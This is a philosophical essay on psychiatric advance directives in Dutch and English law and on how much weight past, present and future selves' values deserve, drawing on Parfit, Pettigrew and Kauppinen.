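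The best trial evidence concerns ordinary psychiatric directives. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 394 people in France with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder to usual care or to an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others. Only 29 of the 196 people offered help used a directive in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from the support itself.

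A fair test of success for P would be whether he kept his belongings, spent less time in hospital, and was glad afterwards that his doctors had acted. Fewer compulsory admissions would be an odd measure, since he is asking for one.

### The law in the Netherlands and in England and Wales

The Netherlands is one of very few places with a law on self-binding. The original statute (Staatsblad, 2006) let hospitals admit and treat patients who were unwilling at the time if they had agreed to it in advance while competent. The government told the senate this would let doctors step in before a patient met the usual test of danger (Eerste Kamer, 2006). The law took effect in 2008. Gergel and Owen note that it didn't require the patient to have lost capacity before treatment began.

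A new act replaced it in 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, set out its main requirements.

- The person must be at least 16 and have capacity, which an independent physician must assess.
- The person must write the directive together with the professional who treats them.
- The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment and say what the treatment should be.
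- It must also set a maximum duration and say when treatment has to stop.

Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time P's early signs would probably have become full mania. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, where very few people have completed a directive. Most of those interviewed were patients with directives or professionals who had worked with them. One nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should start immediately, but authorisation took longer than the three days it should have.

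Dutch law gives less protection to an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment than to an advance request for it. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors may override a refusal if the patient now poses a risk of harm and meets the other criteria for involuntary treatment. A Dutch patient can ask in advance to be treated before meeting these criteria, but can't rule out treatment after meeting them. If the law aimed only to let the well self decide, it would treat both instructions alike.

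In England and Wales, Parliament has legislated for advance choice documents, which let people record their wishes about psychiatric care while they have capacity. Under section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025, health bodies must make arrangements to inform people about these documents and help them write one. NHS Providers explains that clinicians will have to "have regard" to a document and give a reason if they don't follow it. Under the new provisions, set out in *Help and information for patients*, a document may cover a possible application for admission, so P could use one to ask for early detention, but it would not oblige anyone to detain him. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that the Act does not give patients the statutory right that a parliamentary committee had recommended.

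The Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. The duties on advance choice documents are not among the few provisions that *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists as starting on that day or on 18 February 2026. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, Bond Solon expects the reforms to come in gradually over the next ten years. Hospitals can help patients write the documents in the meantime, and the trust that ran the London pilot has started to do so as part of routine care. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* that the trust had helped patients create 77 documents. Some patients doubted that staff would find or follow the documents in a crisis.

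### What the recovered patient can tell us

The strongest reason to follow P's directive and not Margo's is that P will recover. After each admission, he can say whether the doctors came too early or too late, and change his list of signs. One Dutch patient interviewed by van Melle and colleagues said she learned more each time she fell ill and could put more into her directive. A patient who thinks the doctors were wrong can revoke the directive, but can't get back the weeks spent in hospital.

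P's later approval is good evidence because it matches what he said before the episode. It would be much less convincing if he had opposed treatment until the doctors changed his mind, like Pettigrew's man whose government manipulates him into adopting a child. But the self who approves is also the one who wrote the directive, so his approval shows that his wishes when well are stable, not that his wishes when manic deserved no weight.

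Early treatment also removes some of the evidence that would justify it. If doctors admit P when he has only begun to talk fast and nothing terrible follows, he can't know whether they prevented an episode or detained him when he was merely in a good mood.

P's manic and well states alternate, like Sebo's poet and punk musician, so a compromise between them is possible. Another of the Dutch patients wrote that "a bit of excitement is still okay". A directive like that allows some of the pleasure and energy of an episode and calls for treatment only when it goes further. However, this patient admitted that it was hard to tell where ordinary excitement ended.

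### Objections made with capacity

P wants doctors to act while he may still have decision-making capacity. If he has capacity when he refuses, he is like Dworkin's competent Jehovah's Witness, who is allowed the blood he once refused. Munby's objection to irrevocable directives would also apply, since P would be using his self-determination to give it away. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors are usually meant to enforce such contracts when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

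Gergel and Owen answer that the directive should take effect only once the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and that doctors should judge this partly by what is known about that person. They cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. But those people were already ill enough to be in hospital, so the figure is little evidence about someone who has just started to talk faster, which is when P most wants help. Most of the survey respondents also seem to have assumed that they would have lost capacity by the time anyone overruled them, so their support doesn't clearly extend to a directive that takes effect earlier.

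P's list could make assessments more accurate. A doctor who has never met him might take his talk about philosophy for ordinary conversation rather than a warning sign. Relatives often know such signs better than professionals do. One of the Dutch patients recalled that her sister had reported a relapse and the staff had replied that they had seen nothing wrong the day before. Within a few weeks, it was clear her sister had been right.

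The same list of signs could mislead P's doctors. Suppose P becomes religious while he is well and starts quoting the Bible to his friends. His doctors might mistake a lasting change in his values for the start of an episode, and the more he insisted that he meant it, the more manic he would seem. A directive that required several signs together, or a marked loss of sleep, would reduce this risk but also delay treatment in some real episodes.

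The well self can also be wrong about what matters to the ill one. When Jessica is becoming manic, doctors commonly prescribe olanzapine. It makes her gain a lot of weight, and she stops taking it because she doesn't want to be fat. When well, she thinks she should have stayed on it. Her doctors could treat the refusal as a symptom and insist on the drug. They could also take it as a sign that she can't bear the side effect, and help her name a different drug in her next directive. Even if her refusal shouldn't settle what happens during the episode, it gives her a good reason to reconsider the plan afterwards.

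### Whether autonomy belongs to a self or to a whole life

Supporters and critics of self-binding both appeal to autonomy. Pettigrew traces this kind of conflict to the question of what has autonomy. Many philosophers think we reduce people's autonomy when we take away an option they would have chosen. If autonomy belongs to the self at each moment, P's directive reduces the autonomy of the manic P, however grateful he is later. If it belongs to the whole person, P may be fully autonomous, because he has set a course for his life that he will largely endorse.

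We could say that the self has autonomy over its present choices and the person has autonomy over a lifetime. Pettigrew sees two problems with this. First, a self may last for years if its values don't change, so it isn't confined to a moment. Second, we would still need to know which kind of autonomy takes precedence when they conflict, as they do whenever P refuses treatment he asked for in advance.

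Choosing the whole person doesn't automatically favour the well P either, because his manic months are part of his life too. If each of his twenty admissions came with a three-month episode, he has spent five years of his adult life manic. The well P's advantage is that he can take both states into account. He says he knows the difference between being well and unwell but loses sight of it when he is manic. This gives him a good claim to speak for his whole life once he is too manic to know the difference. His claim is much weaker in the first days of an episode, if he can still compare the two states, remembers the empty flat, and says he would rather take the risk this time.

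## Whether abandoned ambitions still count

P's wish for early treatment returns each time he recovers, but many people who give up an ambition never want it again, and no illness explains the change. Parfit offers himself as an example. From the age of seven to twenty-four, he wanted most to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wants to write poems, though he doesn't think poetry any less worthwhile. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write some anyway.

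Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and use music to convey emotions she couldn't put into words. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about this, and now she wants above all to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics, and she has to decide now.

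Her old ambition may be evidence of what she will want later. Two weeks is a short time, and if her love of music might come back, she would be sensible to ask the university to hold her place for a year. But if she is certain that it won't, it is harder to say whether her years of wanting to be a musician should count for anything.

### Ignoring what one used to want

Many philosophers think abandoned ambitions should count for nothing. Richard Brandt, whom Pettigrew quotes, found it strange that anyone would decide what to do for himself partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Richard Hare had wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy. He imagined being offered that job at eighteen, just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Hardly anyone would expect him to hesitate before turning it down.

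The example is persuasive partly for reasons unrelated to the age of the wish. A small boy knows little about driving trains, and a classical scholar might be miserable doing it. The boy may also have wanted the job only on the assumption that he would still want it when he grew up. Parfit calls a desire like this conditional on its own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises tonight, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. If I no longer feel like it, I can stay on the beach without frustrating my earlier wish.

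Not all desires are like this. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his concern will fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. His desire to be a poet was unconditional in the same way, so he can't dismiss it as he can dismiss the swim.

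Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, doubts that conditional desires are as common as Parfit thinks. When people seem to have lost a desire, they may have kept it in a weaker form and acquired a stronger one. If that is true of Blandine, she still has a weak desire to join the band, and she can weigh it like any other present desire.

Another argument supports ignoring unconditional desires once they have gone. Many people think that a person deciding what is best for herself may ignore what strangers want, because those desires aren't hers. Parfit suggests that she could equally ignore desires that aren't hers now. On this view, Blandine has no more reason to join the band for the sake of the girl she used to be than for the sake of a stranger who would enjoy hearing her play. But the argument also applies to future desires. If Blandine will want a pension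 at seventy but doesn't care about one today, it implies that her future desire gives her no reason to start saving.

### Treating all times alike

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued for a timeless view of prudence, which avoids that result. If a holiday in Italy next summer will give me a reason to speak Italian there, it gives me a reason to start learning now, whether or not I feel like it. Nagel was explaining why we should care about the future, but if reasons don't depend on time, a reason should also survive the loss of the desire behind it. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, explicitly includes the past, describing a supremely prudent person as one who always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible.

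Parfit uses his lost ambition to challenge the idea that a rational person tries to satisfy the desires of a whole life. If it makes no difference when he has a desire, he has a strong reason to write poems, because for seventeen years he wanted this more than anything. He thinks most of us would find that hard to believe. But if he may ignore the desire because it is past, timing does matter, and we need another explanation of why he must give his future desires as much weight as his present ones.

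A natural explanation for giving future desires more weight than abandoned ones is that people will feel it when their future desires are frustrated, whereas the boy who wanted to be a poet can't feel disappointed now. Rønnow-Rasmussen challenges this with the example of his own desire that his daughters be happy, whether or not he ever finds out that they are. If only felt satisfaction mattered, fulfilling this desire would have no value unless he learned of it and was pleased.

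Rønnow-Rasmussen also objects to counting every desire by its strength alone. In his example, Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister once strongly opposed selling it but now mildly favors it. If only strength matters, her past opposition outweighs her present preference, and Tom should keep the house even though she would now like him to sell it. One could give past desires less weight than present ones, but Rønnow-Rasmussen fairly objects that nobody has justified the discount. Still, the example shows only that an old desire shouldn't defeat a present one in such a case. The sister's past opposition might still count for something if she, like Tom, no longer minded either way.

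Parfit considers a reason for ignoring some past desires that doesn't depend on when they were held. If someone loses a desire because he now rejects the value judgement behind it, he can usually ignore it, unless he regards the change as a corruption. This lets Ruth ignore her old wish about lamb. It may also let Blandine ignore her ambition, since she no longer values the emotional side of life. It doesn't let Parfit ignore his own past desire, because he still admires poetry and has just become absorbed in other things.

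By the same reasoning, even a person who plans carefully for old age need not plan for every value he expects to have by then. Nagel describes a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. He could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep his options open. But if he is convinced that the later values are worthless, he may refuse to plan for them at all. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give values one now finds contemptible the same weight as values one now believes justified.

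Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, raises a related problem about how well a life goes. Someone may prefer her adventurous youth to the quiet old age she expects, then prefer the quiet life once she is old. If a period of her life is good for her because she favours it, we need to know which preference counts, and a rule that she should satisfy the desires of her whole life doesn't settle this.

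### Deathbeds and the wishes of the dead

Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin suggested a case in which an old value seems to prevail. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has taken pride in facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. He has only minutes to live, so he won't change his mind again. If past values count for nothing, he should send for the priest, but many people feel he would betray himself by doing so.

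Brandt replied that Bill can ignore his new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that Bill then has nothing to base his decision on, since Brandt has already told him to ignore his old values. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, and that terror is interfering with the usual link between what he values and what he does. On this view, Bill's present values still give him reason not to call the priest. In the social media example, by contrast, Pettigrew treats temptation as a brief change of preference.

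He supports his reading with a second case. Brenda, also an atheist, sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a weekend trip to the Vatican. She goes back to it each day, and she finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Few people would think she was wrong to ask, though she has been a believer for only days. The comparison suggests that the doubt about Bill is whether he has really changed, rather than whether his old values should override his new ones. But it would be hard for anyone at the bedside to tell whether he had really changed, and a nurse who refused to fetch his priest because she thought he was still an atheist at heart would be taking on a serious responsibility.

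Wishes about what happens after our death are a better test, because by then we certainly no longer have them. Even so, many of us bury a relative where she asked to be buried. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, only for a flood to destroy it after his death. He thinks we could defend the claim that his life went less well than people had believed, because its main work was in vain. If he expected no afterlife, his desire can't have depended on his continuing to have it, because he wanted Venice to survive after he was gone.

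Those who think that past desires never count can say that we honour the wishes of the dead for the sake of the living. Doing so comforts relatives, and it reassures the rest of us to expect that others will carry out our own wishes. This explains well why we enforce wills. It is less convincing for a request that a dying man made to one friend in private, which the friend could ignore without anyone knowing.

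They can also say that the dead never changed their minds. Parfit varies the Venice case so that he is still alive after fifty years of work and regular donations, but a new passion has made him stop caring about the city. If he now thinks Venice isn't worth saving, he has rejected his old view, unlike the dead man. But if he is only absorbed in something else, he hasn't rejected that view, so this reply doesn't explain why he may stop donating.

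Perhaps the two cases differ because one demands a greater sacrifice. The friends of a dead poet can publish his last poems without giving up their own careers, whereas Parfit would have to spend his working life on something he no longer cares about. On this view, an old ambition can give a person some reason to act, but what he would have to give up will usually outweigh that reason.

Pettigrew's bolder answer is that Blandine's past selves never changed their minds either. Each of them valued music for as long as she existed, like a relative who died with her values intact. He notes that people in Blandine's position often say "I was a different person then". As with the young Russian, this relies heavily on a figure of speech. If Blandine is one woman who has changed her mind, the comparison with the dead fails. If she is a series of selves, her past selves are more like other people,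 and she doesn't have to take account of everyone who ever wanted her to be a musician. Pettigrew therefore needs to explain why she should take account of these selves in particular.

### Debts to a past self

His explanation is that her past selves made sacrifices for her. Under what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves owes it to them to give some weight to what they wanted. He first argues that the principle holds between different people, using the example of Roshni and her grandmother.

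Roshni's grandmother, who has died, did hard manual work to put Roshni's mother through school, and later set aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She never said she wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni knows she did. Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks we can benefit the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued, so Roshni may at least take her grandmother's hopes into account, but whether she must do so depends on several other questions.

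1. Did the grandmother make a sacrifice? She gave up things she loved. Suppose she did so to let Roshni choose university if she wished, and not to make her go.
2. Was the benefit just? Pettigrew admits that private teaching may give a child an unfair advantage. If parents take second jobs to buy their daughter an expensive schooling in a class-ridden society, he thinks she owes their preferences nothing on that account. Suppose that Roshni's benefit was fair.
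3. How much did the sacrifice cost? It cost a great deal, which strengthens the obligation and increases the weight she owes.
4. Could Roshni have refused the benefit? She couldn't refuse it as a child and can't give it back now, which weakens the obligation.

Pettigrew concludes that Roshni has a moderately strong obligation to give her grandmother's wishes some weight. Because Roshni was almost undecided, that weight is enough to tip her towards university.

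Blandine's past selves stayed in to study while their friends went bowling, and without that work she wouldn't have won her place to study physics. So she too owes them something, though less than Roshni owes hers, as they gave up less. That doesn't necessarily mean she should join the band, because she wants to study physics far more than Roshni wants to stay away from university. Pettigrew proposes averaging past, present and future values, so the result depends on how much weight each self gets. The principle also gives little reason to count Parfit's lost ambition to be a poet unless he made sacrifices as a boy that benefit the philosopher he became.

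Robert Nozick objected to a similar principle that would require people to contribute to schemes from which they benefit. He argued that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. Blandine might similarly deny that she owes anything for the evenings of homework. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can be real even if nobody may enforce it, and that some obligations, such as the duty to rescue a drowning child, don't need consent. But he concedes that any decent person would want to save the child anyway, whereas Roshni has no duty to share her grandmother's hopes.

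He then compares a person's selves to a group of captives whose kidnapper lets only one of them at a time make decisions for everyone. Whoever has the power surely ought to consider what the others want, but the other captives will have to live with the decision, and Blandine at fifteen won't. Also, as Pettigrew notes, the captive's duty comes from having power over the others, not from any sacrifice they made. If the comparison worked for past selves, even the small boy who wanted to drive trains would get a say.

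The principle also seems to invite moral blackmail. Nat might do Neil favours to put him under an obligation, as some men listen to a woman's troubles and then think she owes them a romance. Pettigrew answers that Nat has made an investment rather than a sacrifice, like a company that trains a new employee. An action is a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if everything went as intended.

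This deals with Nat's case but has difficulty with Blandine's. In Pettigrew's first description, she practised because she wanted to be a musician, and studied so that she could support herself when music didn't pay. A musical career would have rewarded both efforts, so by his definition they look like investments. He later suggests that she may have studied to put her future self in a strong position to choose. That would be a sacrifice, but Blandine uses the choice it gave her whichever offer she accepts. It is hard to see how choosing physics would wrong the younger self who stayed in to study.

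### Making past efforts count

Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* defends a different reason to look back, one that doesn't involve a debt. Suppose I worked for years on a collection of poems and gave up trying to publish it, and a friend now finds a publisher. Kauppinen thinks this is good for me even if I no longer care, because my work has achieved something worthwhile. He denies that satisfying a past preference is good for me in itself. If I wanted at eleven to spend my fiftieth birthday on a rollercoaster, and at fifty I dread the idea, I have no reason to go. On this view, it matters whether Parfit only wanted to be a poet or wrote poems that someone could still publish.

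Economists may suspect the sunk cost fallacy here. If I have paid 120 dollars for a concert and someone gives me a ticket to a better one on the same night, I should go to the better one, since the money is gone either way. Kauppinen agrees, but he calls a past investment a sunk cost only if nothing I can do will noticeably change its value for me. Although we can't change what happened, later events can change what it amounted to. For example, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on later events.

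Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who nearly ruined his life with drink and drugs in his twenties. Jerry can work for immigrants or for inner-city teenagers, many of whom have problems with addiction. He would be equally happy and do equal good in either job. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has a further reason to choose the teenagers, because he could use what he learned in his worst years, and those years would no longer be a total loss. This wouldn't fulfil an earlier ambition, since all he wanted then was to get drunk. Similarly, Blandine could give her years of practice some further point by teaching a child to play, without joining the band.

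Kauppinen still gives present aims priority by default when a past aim is no more worthwhile, because plans would be useless if we treated them as open to every alternative. But a more worthwhile past aim can override this priority. He imagines a man who grew up in a cult whose project was to fill a lake with rubbish, and who left to develop recyclable solar cells. If the man could now complete either project, he should obviously complete the solar cells. In the reverse case, an engineer close to a breakthrough on the solar cells abandons them to join the cult, and Kauppinen thinks it would be better for him to finish them. In both cases, the value of the project matters more than when he adopted it. Music and physics are both worthwhile, so Blandine may follow her present aim.

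Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, agrees that people can benefit their past selves, and tries to explain why they should. As Kauppinen reports the argument, someone who starts knitting a sweater relies on her future self to respect the effort and finish it. If she ignores her past projects, she is like someone who expects others to return favours but never returns them. Kauppinen objects that the argument treats her as several people when it compares her to someone who owes a favour, but as one person when it accuses her of failing herself. He thinks she is one person throughout, and has the same reason to care about the success of her past efforts as she has for her present ones.

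Kauppinen makes an exception for someone who is estranged from her past self. If Blandine means it when she says she was a different person then, his reason for her to care about those years of practice is weaker. Pettigrew's comparison with Roshni's grandmother then fits better, but Blandine would owe her past self only what she might owe another person who had made sacrifices for her.

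## Pettigrew's proposal to average past, present and future values

If Blandine owes something to the younger self who stayed in to study, she still has to decide how much that self's love of music should count against her present love of physics. Pettigrew proposes that she use a weighted average of her past, present and future values. He compares a person to a company whose members are all her selves. The present self runs the company for now and should choose on behalf of them all.

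### The rule

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. On the ordinary theory, a person scores an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, and adding up the results. She then takes the option with the highest score. Pettigrew keeps this procedure, but he replaces her present utilities with an average of the utilities of all her selves:

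V(a) = Σz Cr(z given a) Σt αt ut(a,z)

- V(a) is the score of option a.
- z is one way the world might turn out, described fully enough to include how her own values develop.
- Cr(z given a) is how likely she now thinks z is if she chooses a, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- t is a time in her life, and so picks out the self she is at that time.
- ut(a,z) is the utility that this self gives to her choosing a when the world turns out as z.
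- αt is the weight of that self. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.
- Σ means "add up", first over the selves and then over the ways the world might turn out.

For each possible outcome, a person making a choice takes a weighted average of the values her past, present and future selves would give it, then multiplies that average by the outcome's probability. Pettigrew lets the weights differ from one outcome to another, because different choices can lead to different later selves.

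The rule may seem unnecessary, since a person's present values can already include concern for what she will want at seventy. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing what a self values at a given time from the combined values a person should use to decide. The utilities in the formula must therefore exclude any concern for what her other selves want, or the rule will count those wishes twice.

### Simpler rules that Pettigrew rejects

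Pettigrew tests the alternatives on Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her council's conservation service. The conservation job would suit her current values better. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and end up slightly more satisfied than she would have been in conservation.

Economists who deny that basic values change can explain the switch from rollercoasters to steam trains by a lasting desire for physical pleasure. The nearest equivalent for Aneri seems to be a desire to get whatever she prefers at the time. If that is all she wants, she must join the police, though the gain is tiny and her values will change a great deal. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to what she values now. The rule also gives poor advice to Chinara, who longs to have written a novel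 but will stop caring about it once she finishes. She will never both have a finished novel and want one, so the rule gives her no reason to start, even though it seems sensible to spend years working towards something you want.

A second approach is to follow the preferences a person would like to have. Someone who watches reality television but wishes he preferred Handel would choose as a lover of Handel would. As with Ruth, these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Pettigrew sees no reason why they should override ordinary preferences when the two conflict, since the man could resolve the conflict either by learning to like Handel or by no longer being a snob about television. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book, suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it. The criticism is fair, because people sometimes put more thought into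 their wishes about their desires than into the desires themselves, as when a gambler wishes he could lose interest in betting.

On a third view, there is one correct set of values, and a person's own values are her best guesses about it. Blandine would then have changed her belief about whether music or physics is more worthwhile, and she could treat this like any other change of belief. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively worse than others, but this view also requires an exact fact about how much better a life in physics is than a life in a band, which he finds implausible. His objection is convincing for careers but less so for Ruth's case, because there may well be a right answer about whether killing animals for food is wrong.

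Pettigrew does treat beliefs in roughly this way, which is why the formula averages utilities but uses only present beliefs. Suppose a woman is planning a walk for a group of friends. She asks each of them how likely rain is and, having heard their answers, relies on her own estimate. This is fair, since they all want the estimate to be accurate. But if she asks what kind of walk each of them enjoys and then plans the one she likes best, the others have a complaint. Pettigrew thinks the same holds between selves. Present beliefs can already take account of a person's past and expected future beliefs, so far as those are good evidence, which they may not be. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that he will soon be convinced he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

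### Fernando's pension

Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can't change his mind later. He would like to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His position is much like the young Russian's, except that nobody has made him a promise.

To see how the rule works, we can invent some utilities for two selves, Fernando now and Fernando in retirement.

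| | Binding himself to charity | Leaving the money to his children |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self | 3 | 8 |

Fernando is certain how his values will change and what each option will lead to, so we can leave out the probabilities. If the present self's weight is w, the later self's is 1 − w. The scores are then:

- Charity: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w
- Children: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

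Charity has the higher average utility if w, the weight Fernando gives his present self, is greater than 5/11, or about 0.45. With equal weights, it wins by 6.5 to 6. If he gives his present self a weight of 0.6, it wins by 7.2 to 5.6. A simple vote between the two selves would be a tie. Pettigrew averages utilities instead of rankings because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a self prefers one option to another.

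### Comparing the values of different selves

Doubling the later self's numbers, to 6 for charity and 16 for the children, raises the threshold to 5/8, or 0.625. At a weight of 0.6, charity now scores 8.4 and the children 8.8, so Fernando should stay out of the scheme.

This is a problem because decision theory ordinarily treats both pairs of numbers as equally good descriptions of the same person. Utilities resemble temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To measure them, we pick any two numbers for the outcomes a person likes least and most, and place everything else between them by asking what risks she would take. If she is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome belongs 70 per cent of the way up the scale. We can't learn from this whether Fernando will care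 more strongly in retirement than he does today. To average the two selves' utilities, we need to put them on one scale.

To compare utilities between selves, we could give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But if someone then imagined a torture worse than any outcome he had considered before, his utility for everything between that and his best outcome would rise. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them in turn. Pettigrew doubts that this always works between selves, because someone without children may be unable to imagine accurately what he would feel as a parent. We might also look for outcomes that both selves value equally. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much as she did before she joined the police, but a complete outcome also includes her job, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more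 than she used to.

Pettigrew's answer is to compare differences. Suppose Fernando judges that the value he places on binding himself to charity will fall by as much as the present gap between it and something he rates at 3. Its later utility is then 3 on his present scale. Suppose he also judges that the value he places on leaving the money to his children will rise by as much as the present gap between it and something he rates at 8. Its later utility is then 8. These two judgements fix the later self's whole scale, so doubling the later self's utilities would contradict Fernando's judgements.

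Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. Aneri might well manage it by looking back after ten years in the police. But she has to choose before she joins, and Fernando before he retires, so both must estimate the strength of feelings they haven't yet had. This resembles the difficulty with Harsanyi's method. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. At a weight of 0.9, for example, Fernando should join the scheme even if we double the later self's numbers. Near the threshold, though, his decision may depend on a comparison he can hardly make.

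Aneri's problem is also harder than Fernando's because her choice affects which values she will have later. Fernando will have the same values in retirement whichever option he takes, so adding 100 to both of his later self's numbers wouldn't change his decision. Aneri will have a police officer's values only if she joins the police, so adding 100 to that self's numbers would favour joining. Fernando therefore needs to know only how large the later self's units are, while Aneri also needs to know where zero is on that self's scale.

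### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality permits almost any weighting of past, present and future values, though some weightings are more reasonable than others. In a later summary of his view, he says that we owe some weight to future selves, because our decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for us, but he doesn't specify how much.

Pettigrew has two objections to equal weights, although they look fair. First, a woman of thirty may share few memories or values with herself at eighty. If she must give both selves the same weight, the decision may hardly feel like her own. Second, equal weights make it too easy to abandon one's values. In Pettigrew's figures for Aneri, her past and present selves each give police work 2 and conservation 6. A future police self would give police work 18, while a future conservation self would give conservation 6.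 With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3 and conservation 6, so police work wins. It wins whenever the future self's weight is more than a quarter.

That may be acceptable for a career. But the same figures could describe someone in an oppressive society who can either campaign for a modest improvement or train herself to love things as they are. With equal weights, she should give up the campaign, a result Pettigrew finds intolerable. He could give no weight to a self who approves of oppression, but that would not settle milder cases in which we would say that someone had sold out.

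We could instead give less weight to selves who are further away in time. Most people already prefer to have good things sooner, partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. But the risk of dying can explain only a little of this preference. If it were someone's only reason for preferring one block of chocolate today to two in a week, he would have to think he had an even chance of dying that week. Pettigrew prefers a reason he takes from Parfit, which is that we may care less about selves to whom we are less connected. Connectedness usually weakens with time, so on this view distance in time matters only as a rough guide to connectedness.

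Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's, judging closeness only by the values that bear on the decision. He thinks this explains why Fernando should join the scheme however strongly his later self will object. As the later self's utilities become more extreme, they move further from Fernando's present ones, so that self gets less weight. But the weight must fall fast enough to offset the stronger objection. If the later self felt ten times as strongly as in our table, Fernando should join only if that self had less than 12 per cent of the present self's weight.

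A rule that gives a later self less weight the more it disagrees is suspicious. It resembles a test of capacity that treats a surprising change of mind as a sign of incapacity. Pettigrew's rule is milder, because it reduces the later self's say without necessarily removing it. Still, Fernando's retired self could fairly complain that he lost influence because he cared so much.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) tests this way of setting weights by reversing the case. In the published book, Fernando's later self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If closeness to her present values decides the weights, she should commit herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at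 least reasonable for her to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. As with the young conservative and his estates, we may sympathize with Fernando more because the money would go to charity than because of anything about his selves.

### Paying to change one's mind twice

Weights based on connectedness can make a person's preferences reverse as time passes. According to Pettigrew, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that this makes such weights irrational. Much of what connects a woman to herself a minute from now, such as the memory of scratching her nose, will be gone within the hour. She is connected to herself a year from now mainly by settled beliefs and character traits, which will hardly weaken over one more hour. So if she discounts by connectedness, an hour's delay matters a good deal if it starts now but very little if it starts in a year.

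The person choosing between one apple and two apples a day later showed the same pattern. Suppose he is due one apple on day 50. Today he would pay a penny to exchange it for two apples on day 51. When day 50 arrives, he would pay another penny to swap back. He ends up with the apple he was originally due and is two pennies poorer. Economists call such a person exploitable. If how much he discounts a reward depends only on how long he must wait for it, he can avoid such losses only by discounting at a constant rate.

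Ahmed argues that rational discounting should follow the same pattern on every date. Pettigrew disagrees, because how strongly a person is connected to tomorrow's self varies from day to day. A woman starting a new job is strongly connected to tomorrow's self because she is likely to remember her first day well the next morning, whereas she may remember hardly anything of an ordinary Friday. But Pettigrew concedes that someone whose days are all alike could discount by connectedness and be exploitable.

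Pettigrew needs an answer to this because his own rule has the same effect. If the present self always gets the most weight, the weights shift as each new self becomes the present one. Two days into her police training, Aneri might prefer a future with some independence at work, and years later she might prefer one with less. Fixed, equal weights would keep her preferences steady, but he has already rejected those.

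Pettigrew answers that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. The person may never be offered both exchanges, and no other set of preferences would serve him better in every situation. Suppose a friend offers him a spare ticket to either of two musicals, and he prefers *Hamilton* in the morning but *In the Heights* by the afternoon. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have avoided paying to switch. But if the morning's choice had been final, that steady preference would have sent him to the show he actually wanted less that morning. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can do better on average by changing them, and we can measure the improvement by what he wants, but when his wants change, we have no fixed standard of improvement.

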